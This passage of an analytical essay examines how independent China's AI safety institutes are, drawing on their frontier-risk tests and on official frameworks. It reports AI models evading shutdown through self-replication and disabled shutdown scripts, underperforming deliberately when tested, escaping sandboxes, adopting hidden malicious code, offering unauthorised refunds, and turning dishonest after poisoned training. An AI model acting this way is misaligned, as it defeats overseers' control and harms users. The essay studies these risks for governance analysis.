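**Cyber offence.** The researchers tested each model in 32 simulated environments, from a single vulnerable machine to networks with working defences. No model completed the longest attack, which required it to break into one network and continue from there into another. This result became less reassuring five months later, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

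The persuasion tests used another AI model as the target, so they provide little direct evidence about how well models persuade people. The researchers also trained two older Qwen models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62% and 49%.

**Deception.** The researchers mixed wrong medical answers into the training data of four open models. Even when only 1% of the data was wrong, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and about 24 in Seed-OSS-36B. Dishonesty also rose on questions unrelated to medicine.

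**Uncontrolled research and development.** These tests used agents that learn from their own experience. Each agent recorded actions that had earned good feedback and consulted that record in new cases. In customer service, where the models had almost never acted unsafely before, ten of the eleven tested did so in at least 90% of cases. A typical fault was offering unauthorised refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with no unsafe actions in any of the four fields tested. There were only 40 cases in all, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the increase.

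In another test, the agents searched online for useful code and found projects containing hidden malicious code. Without a written reminder to be careful, every model adopted the malicious code in more than 80% of 371 cases. The reminder cut this to about 3% for Claude and Gemini but barely helped Kimi or Seed-OSS. A Google model scored the answers, which might have favoured Gemini, but Gemini scored worst without the reminder.

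The self-replication test used older models, from 2024 and the first half of 2025. An agent had to keep its service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The lasting solution was to set up a separate deployment, which two-thirds of the 21 model versions never managed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Because the instructions told the agents to keep the service available, these results are better evidence of an ability to replicate than of a wish to survive.

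### How Chinese developers fare

The February report names Chinese models when they do badly. After the warning about malicious code, all six Chinese models in the table still failed in at least 60% of cases, while three of the four American models failed in 21% or fewer. Customers choosing between Claude and Kimi for programming could use that comparison. This is the best evidence so far that either institute publishes results that embarrass Chinese companies.

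The written summaries sometimes understate the risks shown in the data. According to the text, no model got past up-to-date defences in the cyber tests, but the results show one success out of three for each of MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these successes count towards their overall scores. A heading describes data cleaning as "effective" against dishonesty, although it proved insufficient in the experiment. The conclusions on self-replication mention the two Claude models but not DeepSeek-V3, which did better than one of them.

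Haste seems a more likely explanation than politics. The text also misidentifies the weakest model in the cyber tests, an error that benefits no one, and it discusses failures by Qwen models at length elsewhere.

A more serious gap is that neither report's list of models includes the laboratory's own Intern family. The laboratory also tests far more models than these reports cover. According to Xinhua Silk Road, nearly a hundred large models had gone through its security testing platform by August 2025, in industries including finance and education. The article gives no scores, and many of these tests may concern everyday reliability, since one of its examples is a trick question about an "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. Private testing can help a company fix its product, but the public can't use it to see which companies have a problem.

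### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI now runs its own regular tests. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that 40% of models scored above 80 on one measure of safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every safeguard test. Scores for honesty were lower, with only four models above 80 and 30% of models below 50.

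The 2026 results are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control, the danger Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun have stressed most, had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise.

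Concordia AI has also found a new partner for its work on risk frameworks, Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. In November 2026 Concordia AI published Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download. Five contributors are from Concordia AI, three are from Z.AI, and none are from Shanghai AI Lab.

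## How closely the institutes follow the state's position

A warning from BAAI or Shanghai AI Lab is better evidence of independence if the government had not already given it. When Huang Tiejun told the 2023 conference that people would struggle to control something more intelligent than themselves, no Chinese AI safety framework covered that danger. By November 2026, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, had printed a warning at least as stark.

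### How the official position developed

In 2021, two years before the conference, an advisory body of the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that regulators then cared most about politically sensitive output, and that the 2023 rules on generative AI had the same focus. It also notes that in November 2023 China joined the United States and Britain in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In July 2024, it adds, the Party's leaders set the goal of an AI safety supervision system but did not specify the risks they had in mind.

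That September, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In it, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. This was the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

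In the second version of its framework, from September 2025, TC260 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede a loss of control, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Jiang Chenglong (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, also quotes the framework's warning that terrorists could use AI to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reported incidents of models disabling shutdown scripts so they could keep working, deliberately doing worse when they noticed a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and wants people to monitor whether this outpaces their ability to control it. But the same document calls innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the safety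 risks.

### What the leaders and state media said in 2026

In July, President Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A week later, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, used the Hugging Face break-in to explain loss of control to general readers. Zhong presented both sides of BAAI's 2023 debate, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely and Yann LeCun's objection that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

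Zhong blamed the break-in on American policy, saying it leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. This explanation soon looked incomplete, because in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports.

In September, state security minister Chen Yixin set out a different list of worries in an essay for a CAC magazine. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) counts six main risks, beginning with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen's example was "hostile forces" using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a jump in hacking ability.

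China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds espionage, data leaks, foreign technology restrictions, outdated laws and warfare to the list, but does not mention loss of human control. Chen wanted faster legislation and a national platform to monitor AI risks. In Cowhig's translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he called innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

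Chen's essay came out as American calls to slow AI down were making news. On 10 September Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, relayed a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). By 14 September the same newspaper had attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, in the words of a Straits Times headline. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, read the attack as Beijing's own response, though a newspaper's attack is not a policy document.

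*Qiushi* published the bluntest official warning in November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. The warning is one sentence in a long article mostly about unequal access to AI, slow international rule-making and American export controls, but an editor at *Qiushi*'s website kept it in a much shorter version eleven days later.

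Official China now accepts the danger that Huang and Zhang Hongjiang described. It has not accepted that developers should slow down.

### Where the institutes spoke first

On several points people at the institutes, or at meetings they hosted, spoke before the state did.

| Idea | Institutes and their meetings | The state |
|---|---|---|
| AI may behave well until nobody can switch it off | Huang and co-authors, 2021 | Evasion of shutdown and of tests described in Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
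| AI that copies itself or gains power is a danger | IDAIS statement in Beijing, March 2024 | First framework, September 2024 |
| AI should not improve itself without human approval | Same statement | Concern about self-improvement in Framework 3.0 |
| China needs a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes | Panel at BAAI's conference, June 2024 | Official-backed network, February 2025 |
| Developers should pause | Huang's signature, 2023 | Hostile state-media response to slowing down, September 2026 |

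The IDAIS red lines closely match the first framework, which came only six months later, and senior officials had seen the scientists' statement. But researchers outside China had discussed self-replication and power-seeking for years, so TC260's drafters could have found the same ideas elsewhere. The 2021 norms also show that part of the government wanted human control of AI before BAAI held its best-known conference.

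On self-improvement, the order has since reversed, and the standards committee TC260 has become more cautious in public than BAAI. BAAI's account of its June 2026 conference was optimistic about self-evolving AI, and three months later TC260 treated the same development as a reason for vigilance.

### Where they echo policy and where they depart from it

Fan and Jiang interviewed Zhou Bowen in July 2026 at the conference where Xi had called for human control. Zhou said people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now preferred to compare AI to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a safe foothold. He said a climber should not ignore danger to reach the top, but should not stand still for the sake of safety either. The comparison hardly allows for waiting or turning back, which real climbers sometimes do.

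Zhou contrasted the steady line of China's leaders with swings between the two American parties and disagreement among European governments. Other parts of the interview were less official in tone. He separated the risks of AI as a tool, such as hacking, from the risks of AI as something that thinks for itself. He also recalled that Hinton had once predicted that radiologists' jobs would disappear within five years, and had recently admitted the mistake. Zhou concluded that even the best experts misjudge how technology and society interact, so governance is necessary.

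The following month, Zhou said in TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) that "Safety is not a brake on AI innovation". He thought China and the United States could keep different systems of governance as long as they promptly shared testing methods and incident reports. This practical proposal fits the government's wish for international cooperation and would not require any developer to wait.

The clearest departure from policy is Huang's signature on the pause letter. He signed before the state had said much about slowing down. He later turned towards building defences, a year before Global Times attacked calls to slow down, so the attack cannot explain the change. But the politics had already shifted when Huang changed direction. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese leaders increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

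Zhang's remark in September 2026 that national interests must yield to humanity's survival contradicts state policy less than it seems to. Zhong had ended the July commentary by opposing any country that puts its own security above that of others, which is standard Chinese diplomatic language and usually a criticism of Washington. A Chinese official could read Zhang's sentence as agreement, though the accompanying demand for cross-border supervision goes further.

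By signing the 2024 red-lines statement, BAAI's leaders endorsed compulsory registration and international audits, which together go beyond what the state has accepted. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times, but the government has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. In the statements described so far, BAAI's leaders have not criticised the government for failing to adopt stronger checks.

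### Shanghai AI Lab inside the standards system

Shanghai AI Lab now helps write the rules. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, known as WG9, with Zhou as chair. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the laboratory's partner Concordia AI, lists four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team;
- Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry;
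- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police;
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

No vice-chair comes from an AI company or a university. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, were more ordinary and included agent safety, guardrails, personal data and AI services that imitate people. Loss of control was not on the list, though work on agents could help prevent it.

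Zhou criticised industry on another official platform, the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace*. In a mid-2026 issue, he argued that companies build models first and add safety guardrails later, as summarised in Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). The regulator could easily print this because it supports the case for regulation. The same criticism applies to his own laboratory's SafeWork-R1.

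Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote a commentary on the 2025 framework for the CAC's website. Jiang reports that he called the change from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". The commentary is poor evidence of independence, because Wang was explaining and praising an official document. His emphasis is more interesting, because he could have praised the framework without dwelling on how it went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" to include humanity's long-term survival.

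### China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes

Both institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its leaders present as China's version of an AI safety institute. CnAISDA originated partly at BAAI's June 2024 conference, where Max Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for such a body. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that body, and CnAISDA launched as a coalition in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Singer and colleagues place its centre at Tsinghua University, whose phone number and address it uses.

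CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it leaves testing to members such as Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* calls CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat, and says this may mean that the government had not decided how to handle AI safety or was content to leave things as they were.

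CnAISDA's effect on companies also looks limited. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Chinese developers repeated earlier safety commitments under its name, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed a separate set of international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance among companies elsewhere was also patchy.

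### How analysts explain the experts' warnings

Andrew Yao's speech at the July 2024 conference in Shanghai supports Logogram's view that experts have leeway until the leadership settles on a position. He said that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated", and he later helped to build CnAISDA. Experts can now quote the leadership on the danger of AI, which makes their warnings easier to give but less informative. It would be much more informative if a serving head of BAAI or Shanghai AI Lab called for Chinese developers to slow down, since state media have attacked that idea.

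A second explanation is that experts help shape the state's position. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main route for policy ideas to reach Chinese leaders, and they think a speech by Xi suggests that CnAISDA's members may be influencing the leadership. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the second framework as an account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. If they are right, a scientist may agree with a framework because the scientist or close colleagues helped to write it, not because the scientist is echoing the state.

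The evidence that scientists influence officials is mostly timing and access, and neither proves that a particular scientist changed an official's mind. Influence also discourages public criticism in a way that is hard to see from outside, because someone who chairs a state committee has a reason to raise objections only in its meetings.

Some warnings may be attempts to gain international standing. Logogram thinks this is plausible for experts who want to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists, and more likely when their interest in the subject is recent and shallow. This explanation fits Huang poorly, because he has written about superhuman machines since 2015. Zhou began discussing the subject publicly later, but his laboratory's tests take far more work than a speech. The desire for standing may explain the government's behavior better than the scientists'. Singer and colleagues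 think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

The most sceptical explanation concerns what "safety" means. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined CAC-backed standards that took effect in November 2025. They list 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions sold as a supplement treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to name exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none, and Alibaba's Qwen3 named some while promoting the government's efforts.

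Colville is right that a Chinese promise of "AI safety" may include censorship, and Chen's essay shows how high political security ranks. But the frameworks also cover risks that political security doesn't explain, such as a model disabling its shutdown script, which would be a problem for any government. Chinese institutions can work on both kinds of safety at once, as BAAI did with FlagEval. The practical question for Zhou's working group, which has a vice-chair from a police research institute, is how much effort it puts into each.

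### Criticism of the state's own uses of AI

Zhou has criticised companies, and Zhang has criticised companies and countries in general, but neither criticism is about how the Chinese state uses AI, for example in policing or censorship. Directors are unlikely to raise that subject in magazine articles and interviews, and researchers at either institute may have raised it in technical papers or private memos. FlagEval's test for slander of the Party shows that BAAI has helped to measure compliance with political controls.

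State funding cannot explain why one institute would criticise its government and another would not. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it is formally less separate from its funder than BAAI, which is a separate legal entity. The British institute's Kimi K3 result embarrassed a Chinese company, just as Shanghai AI Lab's tests have embarrassed American ones. Comparing their independence would require results unwelcome to each institute's own government.
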